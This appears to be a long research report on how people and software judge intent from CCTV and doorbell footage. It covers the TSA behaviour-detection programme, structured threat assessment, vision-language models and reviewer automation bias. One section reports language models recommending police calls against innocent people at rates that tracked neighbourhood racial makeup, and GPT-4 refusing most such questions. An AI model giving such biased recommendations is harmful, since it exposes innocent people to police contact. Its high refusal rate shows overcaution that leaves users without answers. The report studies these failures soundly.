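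Peng and colleagues used an image-recognition network to describe what each person was looking at, then measured how similar these descriptions were within each group. The average correlation was 0.69 among operators and 0.67 among novices, a small but consistent difference. They also trained a program to tell from a person's gaze whether they were an operator, and it was right about 70% of the time. They counted only the best of eight stretches of each clip, which would push the score above 50% even with random guessing. However, the program also beat a version that used scrambled data.

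These results show that operators look at somewhat different things, but not whether they judge better. Peng and colleagues describe earlier findings on that question as mixed. The best evidence that operators judge better comes from Petrini and colleagues, who used the same clips and found that operators predicted violence more accurately than novices.

### Lie detection and the airport programme

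Lie detection has been studied much more, and in a laboratory the researcher knows who is lying. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this research while examining a programme that looked for dangerous air passengers. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) draws on four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), which together covered more than 400 studies. People who judged from behaviour were right about 54% of the time, little better than chance. One of the meta-analyses found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others.

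A likely reason is that the popular signs of lying are unreliable. GAO cites weak correlations between deception and fidgeting, shifts of posture or lack of eye contact. Many people also expect liars to move their hands and feet more, but in experiments liars moved less. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson note that a well-known police interrogation method teaches that liars avoid eye contact, although some experiments suggest that liars hold it more than honest people do.

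The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, extended this approach from detecting lies to judging intent in a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques. The TSA spent about $900 million on the programme between 2007 and 2012, and by 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports.

The officers worked in pairs and watched people in the security queue for signs of stress, fear or deception. Each sign carried points. According to the TSA, an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. If a passenger's points reached a threshold, the officers searched their belongings, checked their documents and talked to them, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the total was higher still or if they found something such as a forged document.

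Screening airport passengers for signs of fear works only if people who intend harm feel afraid, show it, and show it more than other passengers do. Many passengers are late, afraid of flying or on their way to a funeral, and may show similar signs. Someone who intends harm may be calm if he believes in what he is about to do.

Over two years at 49 airports, the officers selected about 61,000 passengers for the second step and referred about 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365. That is 0.6% of those selected, or one arrest for every 36 hours of questioning and searching. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, drugs, undeclared currency and forged documents, which suggests that many arrests came from checking records and bags.

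The low yield doesn't by itself show that the officers were bad at judging intent. An estimated 1.3 billion people passed through the 176 airports in those two years. If ten of them had been planning attacks, a method that caught all ten and wrongly stopped only 1 in 20,000 of the rest would still have stopped 65,000 innocent people. The programme's weakness was that nobody could show the signs worked.

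The strongest apparent evidence for the programme came from a study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. It found the method between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. GAO found several problems with the comparison. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, so they may have searched them less thoroughly. Those passengers also started with few or no points, while the others had already reached the first threshold, and both groups needed the same total to be referred to the police. This made passengers picked at random less likely to be referred, and therefore less likely to be arrested, which biased the arrest figures in the programme's favour.

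GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers whom officers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. But when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others of similar physical appearance, the difference disappeared. The researchers attributed the original result largely to profiling. Any test that counts how often other staff share an observer's suspicions can mislead in the same way, because the staff and the observer may both be reacting to the passenger's appearance.

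The officers did not apply the signs consistently either. Their referrals ranged from none to 26 per 160 hours of work. Differences between airports explained much of this variation, and the TSA suggested that passengers and local police practices might differ too. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently.

The department disputed GAO's reading of the literature, citing a 2013 report by the research organisation RAND. GAO acknowledges that RAND saw both current value and unrealised potential in using behavioural signs as part of a wider system. RAND also described the methods for measuring that potential as poorly developed.

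The TSA then shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) concluded that only three of those sources provided valid evidence, and that 28 of the 36 signs had none. Most of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Some of the 28 signs might still work, but the agency had been stopping passengers for a decade without establishing whether they did.

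Quiet Skies, another TSA programme, used undercover air marshals to observe travellers' behaviour, including how close they stood to the boarding area (The Hill, *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*). Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced its end in June 2025. The Washington Examiner quotes her as saying it had never stopped a terrorist attack and cost roughly $200 million a year. She also accused the previous administration of using it against political opponents. Even if the programme never stopped an attack, that doesn't show how well the marshals read behaviour.

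### Human judgement against a fixed rule

The airport programme combined personal impressions with a points system, and psychologists have long argued about which of the two to trust. The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the modern form of the argument in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts of a case in their head, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them, for instance by adding points for each one. Meehl collected studies that compared the two on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the expert. Results were broadly similar in later reviews of many more studies, although the rule's advantage was often small.

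One explanation is that a rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas people's answers vary. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers' moods changed how suspicious they found CCTV footage. People also tend to give vivid facts too much weight and base rates too little.

Meehl compared ways of combining information, not ways of collecting it. A guard who asks a man about his wife is collecting information, and a rule could then include the man's answer. So a person may be indispensable for collecting information and still be worse than a simple rule at weighing it.

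The rule also has to be sound. The airport points system resembled a statistical method, but nobody had established that its signs predicted anything, and officers disagreed about when a sign was present. Developing a sound rule requires many past cases with known outcomes. There may be enough shoplifting cases, but terrorist attacks are so rare that the estimated weight of each fact would be very uncertain.

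The standard defence of human judgement is that people notice exceptional facts. Meehl himself gave the best-known example, in which a rule predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to include in such a rule, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. In the shopping centre, the equivalent might be learning that the man at the door is a plain-clothes guard hired that morning.

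People may see too many cases as exceptions that justify overriding a rule. In an invented example, a rule classifies 1,000 cases as threatening or harmless and gets 800 right, and a reviewer reverses 100 of its answers.

| Rule's errors among the 100 reversed answers | Correct answers lost | Cases right in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 820 |
| 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 30 | 70 | 760 |

Reversing the rule's answers reduces errors only if the rule was wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer picks. This rule is wrong in 20% of cases overall, so the reviewer must pick cases in which it is wrong more than two and a half times as often. If it is wrong in 30% of the cases picked, the reviewer has shown some skill at finding errors but has still made the results worse. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a reviewer who prevents one bombing and causes several wasted searches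 may be right to intervene.

A broken leg is a good reason to overrule a prediction because anyone can verify it and its effect is obvious, whereas neither is true of an impression that someone "looked shifty". To benefit from exceptional facts, an organisation could ask reviewers to name the fact each time they overrule a score, then check later how often they were right. For judgements of intent, it can check only the cases where the person's actual intent eventually becomes known.

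### Structured assessment and the time it takes

Structured professional judgement is a compromise between the two methods. The assessor works through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence and uses written definitions to decide whether each is present. The list helps the assessor avoid forgetting a factor or fixing on one striking detail. Instead of adding up a score, the assessor then considers how the factors fit together in this case, along with anything unusual that the list omits, and judges how serious the concern is and what to do about it.

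The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is one example, designed to assess people who might carry out an ideologically motivated attack alone. Eight of its 18 indicators are warning behaviours, such as planning or preparing an attack, telling a third party about it (known as leakage), and a growing sense that violence is the only option left. The other ten are longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, or dependence on an online community.

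Suppose software flags an account for the message "everyone will remember Friday". The message could be leakage or could be about a party. To find out, an assessor would want the earlier messages and any replies. Friends or relatives might know about a grievance, an employer about a recent dismissal, and the police about weapons. If nobody has spoken to the family, the assessor should record the family's concerns as unknown, because recording them as absent would make an uninvestigated person look safe.

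Adiarte and colleagues credit TRAP-18 with strong reliability, meaning that different assessors reach similar ratings, and with predictive validity. The second claim needs some caution because, in one of the two studies they cite, the researchers describe their work as "postdicting" violence, meaning that they applied the protocol to people whose actions were already known. Such a study can show that the indicators distinguish attackers from others in the records, but this is easier than forecasting because investigators look much harder into someone's past after an attack than before one.

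The protocol also depends on timely records from several professions, which are often scattered. Adiarte and colleagues conclude that this limits its use when an officer faces an imminent threat. TRAP-18 also doesn't cover how people move in the moments before an attack. It was not designed to assess a possible robber, such as the man at the jeweller's door, and the camera would show hardly any of its indicators anyway.

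Even good evidence about how well people judge intent from a short clip therefore doesn't apply to judgements made after an investigation, or vice versa. Viewers in the street-crime experiments had about 15 seconds of silent video and no way to learn more. An investigator can read, ask questions, wait, and change their mind when an answer proves false. Even a short conversation can help if the questions are good. GAO reports more promising results when interviewers ask questions that a liar has not prepared for, although the airport programme did not use that technique.

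Few organisations can investigate every alert. If the invented site spent 13 minutes on each of its 592 daily alerts, as the airport officers did on each referral, the work would take 128 hours a day instead of ten. The reviewer's first look can still be useful for deciding in which cases the guard should ask a question. A reviewer who has to decide from the clip alone whether the man means harm faces a task that experienced people got wrong about three times in ten in the more favourable tests.

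## How well machines judge intent, and what limits them

A human reviewer who can't tell what a man in a silent clip intends can radio the guard, but software can use only the sources its designers have connected to it, often just the clip. Developers have tried to infer intent from footage by training software to reproduce the labels people gave to past incidents, measuring faces and movements, calculating which goal best explains someone's actions, and asking a language model what is happening.

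### Labels, movements and faces

A classifier trained on past incidents can appear to judge intent because many of its labels already include a judgement of intent. For example, one set of instructions that Benschop and colleagues gave their models defined burglary as unauthorised intrusion "to commit theft". A camera can record someone climbing through a window at night, but the footage may not show whether that person is a burglar or a tenant who has lost her keys. The classifier learns only that such footage usually carries the burglary label. Somebody had established or assumed the climber's intent in the training footage, but nobody has done so for the tenant, so the classifier may well label her a burglar.

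Collections of past incidents also consist mostly of plans that somebody carried out. A man who studied a jeweller's door for an hour and then lost his nerve would either be missing from them or appear as an example of normal behaviour.

Other software estimates the position of a person's joints in each frame and calculates speed, stride and posture from the resulting stick figure. Yao and colleagues point out that this discards the person's identifiable appearance, which helps with privacy. But a hidden weapon, a bad hip or new shoes could each cause an odd walk. In the experiments described earlier, people watching for concealed devices did little better than chance, which is some reason to doubt that a person's walk reveals much about what they are carrying. Software could, however, measure differences too small for people to see.

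Emotion-recognition software finds a face, measures features such as the brows and mouth, and assigns a label such as anger or fear. Judging intent this way takes two inferences, from the face to a feeling and from the feeling to a purpose. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for the first inference and found it weak. Angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. The link between expressions and feelings also varies with culture and situation. The labels used in training typically come from actors who posed an expression or from annotators who named one, so a high test score may only mean that the software reproduces those labels.

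The second inference has the same flaw as the airport programme, because fear is a poor guide to who means harm.

A cruder approach is to infer criminality from people's faces rather than their behaviour. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) cites a paper on detecting "criminal tendency" from facial images that now carries a retraction notice. Appearance can still affect the judgements of general-purpose models, which is presumably why *FairLens* (2026), a fairness test, includes the question "Does this person look like a threat in this image?"

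### Working backwards from actions to goals

A planning program takes a goal and works out which actions would serve it. Inverse planning takes the actions and asks which goal would have made them sensible. It needs a list of possible goals, a starting probability for each, and a model of how people with each goal would act. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(goal | actions) = P(goal) × P(actions | goal) ÷ (the sum of that product over all the goals)

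Suppose the guard walks past the jeweller's three times, and each time the man at the door leaves and then comes back. As before, 1 in 1,000 people who linger there is planning a robbery, and for now we assume everyone else is waiting for somebody. A robber wants to avoid the guard but loses sight of the shop when he leaves, so the planning model predicts that he leaves 60% of the time when the guard passes. Someone who is waiting might miss the person he came to meet, so the model predicts that he leaves only 10% of the time.

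The chance of leaving three times in a row is 0.6³, or 0.216, for a robber and 0.1³, or 0.001, for someone who is waiting. The middle column of the table gives the result. The last column adds a third goal by assuming that 1 in 100 of the people at the door is an unlicensed street trader, who avoids the guard as often as a robber does.

| Goal | Probability with two goals | Probability with three goals |
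|---|---|---|
| Waiting for somebody | 82% | 29% |
| Planning a robbery | 18% | 6% |
| Trading without a licence | Not considered | 64% |

The arithmetic is right in both columns, but the first leaves out a possible goal, which makes the man look nearly three times as likely to be a robber. Both columns also treat his three departures as separate pieces of evidence. If he moved each time because he was standing in the guard's path, the second and third departures add no further evidence.

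The 60% and 10% have to come from somewhere. Designers often assume that people usually, but not always, choose the action that serves them better:

odds of leaving = e^(b × (value of leaving − value of staying))

Here b reflects how consistently people act in their own interest. With b set to 1, a 60% chance of leaving means the robber values leaving about 0.4 units more than staying, and a 10% chance means the other man values leaving about 2.2 units less than staying. Somebody has to choose those values or estimate them from people whose goals are known.

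An advantage of inverse planning is that reviewers can inspect its assumptions. A reviewer who knows about the street traders can object to the first column, which is harder to do with a classifier's score. Researchers have also begun to automate the choice of what to include in the model. AutoToM, a system cited in *Mind the Motions* (2025), automates both inverse planning and the discovery of the model behind it.

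### Asking language models whether to call the police

A language model doesn't need a list of goals, because its training text contains many explanations for why a stranger might be at a door. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how three models of the time used those explanations. They used 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had shared in 2019 on Neighbors, Ring's social network. Each video showed one person and came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area.

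Paid annotators recorded what the person did. In 39% of the videos, they saw a theft, a break-in or an attempted break-in. In the rest, the person waited at the entrance, left quickly or talked to a resident.

The researchers gave each model up to ten frames per video and told it that the frames showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home. In separate requests, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police, repeating each question three times.

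| Share of "yes" answers | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a crime happening? | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Should the police be called? | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Should the police be called? (videos with no annotated crime) | 12% | 39% | 43% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals, which made up 81% of its responses to the police question. In one video, a person stood near a door looking at some papers. GPT-4's answer to the first question was that no crime appeared to be happening, but its answer to the police question was that they should be called, because the person was "suspiciously lingering" and might be stealing mail. The annotators had described the person as waiting for a resident to come to the door.

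Answering "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a neighbour who sees a stranger trying car doors might reasonably ring the police before any theft occurs. It is harder to defend recommendations that depended little on the events in the video, as some did. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, Claude recommended calling the police for 45.4% of videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without. Its ability to tell the two apart there, measured by d′, was practically zero.

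The researchers gave the models no locations, yet the answers varied with the neighbourhood. When the researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day and other factors, they found that GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often where more residents were white. They estimated that GPT-4's rate was about 16 percentage points lower in a neighbourhood that was 75% white than in one that was 25% white, and that Gemini's was about 8 points lower. Claude's smaller difference could have been due to chance. Houses and streets visible in the frames presumably gave the models some indication of the area.

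However, when a crime did occur, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white neighbourhoods (65%) than elsewhere (52%). Darker skin did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the police, so checking only for skin-tone bias would have missed the neighbourhood effect.

Jain and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so they were guessing when they said residents would be unlikely to call the police over harmless visits as often as Gemini and Claude recommended. People tend to post videos on Neighbors because something worried them, so the sample isn't typical of what doorbell cameras record.

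These results describe models from early 2024, and no repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The closest recent study is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which gave eleven models written emergency calls with and without a description of the suspect as a Black man. In three of five scenarios, the description made no measurable difference overall. It slightly raised the urgency of an English call about an aggressive drunk outside a bar and had the opposite effect in another scenario. Because the transcripts stated the suspect's race outright, the study can't show whether newer models still respond to the look of a neighbourhood.

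### Drift towards innocent explanations

Other researchers have found the opposite error. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (Domingos, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models have a "normality bias" and tend to describe a crime as something milder. This is partly because their training material contains far more ordinary life than surveillance footage of crimes. The researchers argue that step-by-step reasoning can make the bias worse, because it adds harmless details about the place and the people.

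One proposed correction uses three models. A "supervisor" decides what to explore, a "detective" writes questions about the video, and a "witness" answers them. After this neutral inquiry, the witness answers a fixed set of questions designed to bring out signs of crime, and the supervisor classifies the video using all the answers.

The researchers tested the method on UCF-Crime and on a collection of sharper videos. They reported F1, a score that combines precision and hit rate:

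F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

| Method | Detecting a crime, UCF-Crime | Naming the crime, UCF-Crime | Detecting a crime, sharper videos | Naming the crime, sharper videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 40.3% | 48.3% | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| Layered reasoning without the crime questions | 51.7% | 29.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Inquiry about events, then the crime questions | 52.1% | 42.7% | 87.8% | 51.9% |

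The correction clearly beat a single direct question at detecting crimes. But on UCF-Crime, layered reasoning did almost as well without any crime questions, and the direct question was still the best at naming the crime. All four ordinary reasoning methods tested also detected crimes better than the direct question. This counts somewhat against the claim that reasoning pushes models towards innocent explanations, although the same methods were much worse at naming the crime.

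F1 also hides the correction's effect on innocent people. In a test with 100 criminal and 100 ordinary videos, a program could get an F1 of 52% by catching 35 crimes with no false alarms, or by catching 60 and wrongly flagging 71 ordinary videos. If it flagged every video, it would score 67%. Domingos and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so their results don't show how many more false accusations the correction produces.

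In Yao and colleagues' tests, with the best-performing set of instructions, listing the abnormal behaviours raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's correct flags from 45 to 533 per 1,000 abnormal clips, but also raised its false flags from none to about 124 per 1,000 abnormal clips. Where incidents are much rarer than in a test collection, the false flags could easily outnumber the correct ones.

Not every model shows this drift, and correcting it doesn't always reduce precision. *SmartHome-Bench* (2025) tested models on home-camera videos with two sets of instructions, one framed around detecting anomalies and the other around detecting normality. Switching from the first to the second raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's hit rate from 31% to 65% and slightly raised its precision. The same switch lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hit rate from 81% to 65% but improved its precision. A buyer would have to measure which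 way a particular model leans, and do so again after changing the instructions.

### Tests of intent on newer models

To compare machines fairly with people, researchers must ask both the same questions about the same footage. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Players' choices change the story, and the game's script and records show what the characters want and what each choice leads to. People and models watched a clip, read a short background and chose from six answers. The researchers replaced names in case the models had memorised guides to the game.

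| Question type | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising intent (74 questions) | 93% | 85%, GPT-4o |
| Predicting behaviour (78) | 88% | 74%, GPT-4o |
| Inferring emotion (120) | 91% | 77%, GPT-4o |
| Tracing an outcome to its cause (95) | 86% | 71%, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Working out what a different choice would have led to (50) | 88% | 62%, Gemini 3 Pro |

People did better than the models throughout, but their lead on intent was only six questions and could be chance. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did slightly better on intent with 32 silent frames than Gemini 3 Pro did with full video and sound. People's lead in predicting behaviour was larger, and it matters more to control room staff, who want to know what someone will do next.

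This is a fair comparison of people with machines, but both would probably score lower on real surveillance footage. The game's writers and performers wanted players to understand the characters, whereas a robber tries to hide his intentions.

*OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), a test from the home-camera maker Wyze, gave 32 models clips that camera owners had posted on the company's forum. Of the 2,254 questions, 187 were about the subject's intent, with four possible answers. Among the newest models, Gemini 4 Argon got 87% of these right and GPT-6 Astra 85%. Older models did much worse, with 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% for GPT-4o.

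The test also asked what the homeowner should do, with answers ranging from doing nothing to reporting the incident. Gemini 4 Argon chose correctly 89% of the time and GPT-4o 55%. Among tests of 2026 models, this one comes closest to Jain and colleagues' question about the police, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often a model chose to involve the authorities when nothing was wrong.

The scores may overstate the leading models' ability. GPT-6 Astra and two older Gemini models drafted the questions, and models from those two families took the top four places. The test has no human scores, and some of its questions are about animals, such as a cat heading to a litter box. The researchers required every answer to have visible support in the frames. That is sensible for a test, but it excludes cases the frames can't settle, which control-room staff can't avoid.

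Gemini 4 Argon also correctly answered only 66% of the questions about the order of events, which can be crucial to judging intent. A model that picks the right purpose but gets the order wrong may be relying on what usually happens in such scenes. Its 87% on four-way questions cannot be compared with the 73% and 65% that people scored on the Nottingham street clips, because those clips were harder to interpret and had different answer choices.

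Krüger, Warner and Vetter (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 with human samples on three established written tests of social understanding. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy at spotting social blunders in stories, matched typical adults on a second test and beat them on a third. But in written tests, someone has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into words.

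### Missing inputs, weak inference and unknown intent

Software can misjudge intent because it lacks a crucial fact, because it draws the wrong conclusion from the facts it has, or because nobody has reliable records of true intent to train and test it on. Better models mainly help with the second problem.

Giving a model sound as well as video can help. When Huang and colleagues removed the sound, Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy fell by about 6%, with some of the largest losses on questions about emotion. Without sound, it was more likely to misread scenes in which a character's posture was friendly but their words were hostile.

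Organisations can also connect software to their own records, and vendors now advertise systems that check door-access records and site policy before closing an alarm. These are vendors' claims, so a buyer should ask how many real incidents such a system has closed by mistake. The idea is sound, because a record that a cleaner started her shift at ten may explain a figure in a corridor better than more video could. But an access record identifies only a badge, which someone may have stolen, and a cleaner who is allowed in the building can still steal a laptop.

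More data doesn't guarantee a good judgement either. *SmartBench* (2026) tested language models on the states of devices in smart homes and concluded that home assistants built on them remain unreliable at detecting anomalies. The shortage of data is shrinking where an organisation has useful records and may lawfully combine them, but it remains severe for a stranger in a public street, about whom the organisation may know nothing.

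Inference is improving fastest. Newer models raised the score on OpenHome's intent questions from 51% to 87% with the same clips. Smaller models can improve too. In *THG-Omni* (2026), a specially trained model scored 71% on questions about social situations in videos, compared with 54% for its 7-billion-parameter baseline.

Those averages can hide fragile reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys evidence that models which pass standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs can fail when the wording changes slightly. Much of that evidence concerns older models, so the weakness may have lessened.

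Errors about basic facts can also cause a system to misjudge intent. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four systems on 118 minutes of published British police body-camera footage. Their own system did best on most measures, but the footage did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. If someone says "I'm going to kill you", that mistake attributes the threat to the wrong person. The recordings over-represent severe and heavily edited incidents, so routine footage might produce fewer errors.

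Reliable records of intent are scarce, and that is hardly changing. Jain and colleagues' annotators labelled what they saw people do. OpenHome's answers reflect what a viewer can reasonably conclude from the frames. The game has a definite answer for each character because a writer invented it. Researchers can get similar certainty by giving actors a goal and filming them, but actors may not move like people with something to lose. Confessions and convictions cover only some of the people who were caught. Asking visitors about their intent at the time works if they are honest, but those with the most to hide have a reason to lie.

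Wrong labels limit how precisely a test can measure a model's accuracy, however good the model is. If a model agrees with the labels 87% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 97%. Nobody knows whether 10% or 40% of the labels for strangers' intentions are wrong.

The one kind of label organisations collect in large numbers is the verdict a reviewer enters when closing an alert. Software trained on these verdicts learns to predict what reviewers will decide. If reviewers regularly mistake street traders for thieves, the software will learn to make the same mistake, and tests against the same verdicts will count it as correct.

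## How people perform when they review a machine's alerts

The software's label, the length of the queue and the penalty for a wrong dismissal can all affect how a reviewer judges an alert. The same person might therefore judge the same footage differently if they came across it by chance on a monitor.

### From the label to the verdict

At the higher threshold, 16 of the invented site's 592 daily alerts are real, so before opening a clip, a reviewer there should put the odds of a real incident at 1 to 36. If the alert about the man at the jeweller's door arrives labelled "suspected robber", with a red box around him, the label makes a real incident seem far more likely than that.

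In the clip, the man glances repeatedly at the guard. In the earlier example, robbers were five times as likely as other people to do this, so a reviewer might raise the odds from 1:36 to 5:36, a probability of about 12%. But if the software raised the alert because of those glances, the original odds already take them into account, and the reviewer has counted the same evidence twice. Reviewers can avoid this only if they know which features of the clip produced the score.

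The red box can also draw attention away from the rest of the picture. A reviewer studying the man may overlook a pickpocket a few metres away, much as people watching a fight in an alley failed to report a woman leaving a parcel.

Time pressure adds to these problems. The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* describes research in which CCTV operators seemed to wait about two seconds before judging suspicious behaviour, perhaps to take in more of the scene. Waiting two seconds on each of 592 daily alerts adds up to about 20 minutes, and a reviewer who has fallen behind may be tempted to skip the wait. In *See no evil*, a review of research on camera operators, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues add that overload can make people rely more on rules of thumb and personal prejudices, such as a suspicion of young men in hooded tops.

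Finally, the reviewer has to confirm or dismiss the alert, and being wrong has a price either way. If p is the probability that the incident is real, a reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost low should confirm when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A reviewer who might lose their job over a missed robbery, but would only be embarrassed by a needless call to the guard, could treat a miss as 20 times as bad as a needless call. They would then confirm any alert they thought had more than a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being a robbery. This calculation includes only the consequences for the reviewer, not the harm to an innocent man whom the guard questions. If the guards complain about every needless call and nobody discovers the misses, the reviewer has reason to dismiss more alerts instead.

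### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. A reviewer with this bias tends to confirm false alerts.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI and human judgement, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions about breast X-rays that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

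People can also follow advice that contains no information. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* reports on an experiment at the University of California, Merced, that simulated life-or-death decisions. The robots gave random advice, and the researchers had told participants that the machines had limited abilities and might be wrong. About two-thirds of the participants still changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them.

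However, people also overrule machines that are right, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites evidence of this. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes three experiments in which people in London decided whether two pictures showed the same person, with help from a face-recognition system. The system made no mistakes on these pictures, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 100%, but nobody did. Reviewers need to doubt the alerts that are likely to be wrong, and telling them to be more sceptical of every alert would prevent some errors and cause others.

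Training may keep AI assistance from increasing people's mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Hybrid Security Systems*, trained and untrained people performed surveillance tasks with and without AI assistance. With assistance, untrained people worked faster and found more targets but made more mistakes. Trained people also found more targets with assistance, and their rate of mistakes did not change.

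### Ignoring alerts after many false ones

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital staff call it alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted people's work with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most participants responded to a share of the alarms that was about equal to the share that were true.

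At the invented site, where only 2.7% of alerts are real, a reviewer who behaved like that would ignore nearly all of them. Because reviewers are paid to open alerts, they would more likely glance at each one before dismissing it. This neglect may go unnoticed, because a reviewer who dismissed all 592 alerts unopened would be right 97% of the time, and a manager who tracked only the share of correct verdicts would think they were doing well.

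False alarms don't always lead people to ignore genuine ones. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Wickens, Rice and others in which air traffic controllers kept responding to genuine warnings of conflicts between aircraft, although many other warnings were false. Controllers also track the aircraft themselves, so they have another way to recognise a real conflict. A reviewer who has only a silent clip has less information for judging whether an alert is genuine.

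Some of the clearest reports of alarm fatigue come from security operations centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's computer networks for break-ins. Most of the alerts their software raises are harmless. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming the queue by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. These habits create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

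The same analyst can trust the machine too much and also ignore too many of its alerts. An analyst who opens only alerts marked "high" accepts the software's ranking without question and misses every real attack that it marked "low".

### Relaxing watch over everything else

Reviewers can also become less careful about the material that the software leaves unflagged. Researchers call this complacency and have measured it by having people monitor an automated system that occasionally fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of the system's failures when it was less reliable, but even then they detected errors less well than people who did the task by hand.

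Good software can make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites the extreme case of systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. No camera scanner is nearly that dependable, but staff rarely learn of a scanner's misses, so it may seem more dependable than it is.

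In the shopping centre, an operator who still has a wall of monitors might stop looking at it once the software is running. The software detects only the kinds of event it was built to find, so a scanner built to find fights would not flag somebody leaving a parcel. Reviewers who see only alerts have no other feeds to neglect, so the complacency is more likely to come from their manager, who may cut the number of operators or stop auditing unflagged clips because the system seems to work.

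More precise software should reduce alarm fatigue, but it may make reviewers more complacent. An organisation that buys a better detector therefore has more reason to audit what the detector does not flag, even though the audit will seem less necessary.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Organisations usually justify human review by assuming that a person and a machine together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

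On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, margin of error −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as a reviewer does when confirming or dismissing an alert.

The average combines two opposite results. Combining people and AI improved on both when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research group, which used the same design and AI accuracy for both. The first three rows of the table give those results.

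| | Fake hotel reviews | Pictures of birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Best possible result from choosing between their answers | 88% | 95% |
| Person picked the right answer when only one was right | 60% | 86% |
| Always following the better party would have picked it | 69% | 61% |

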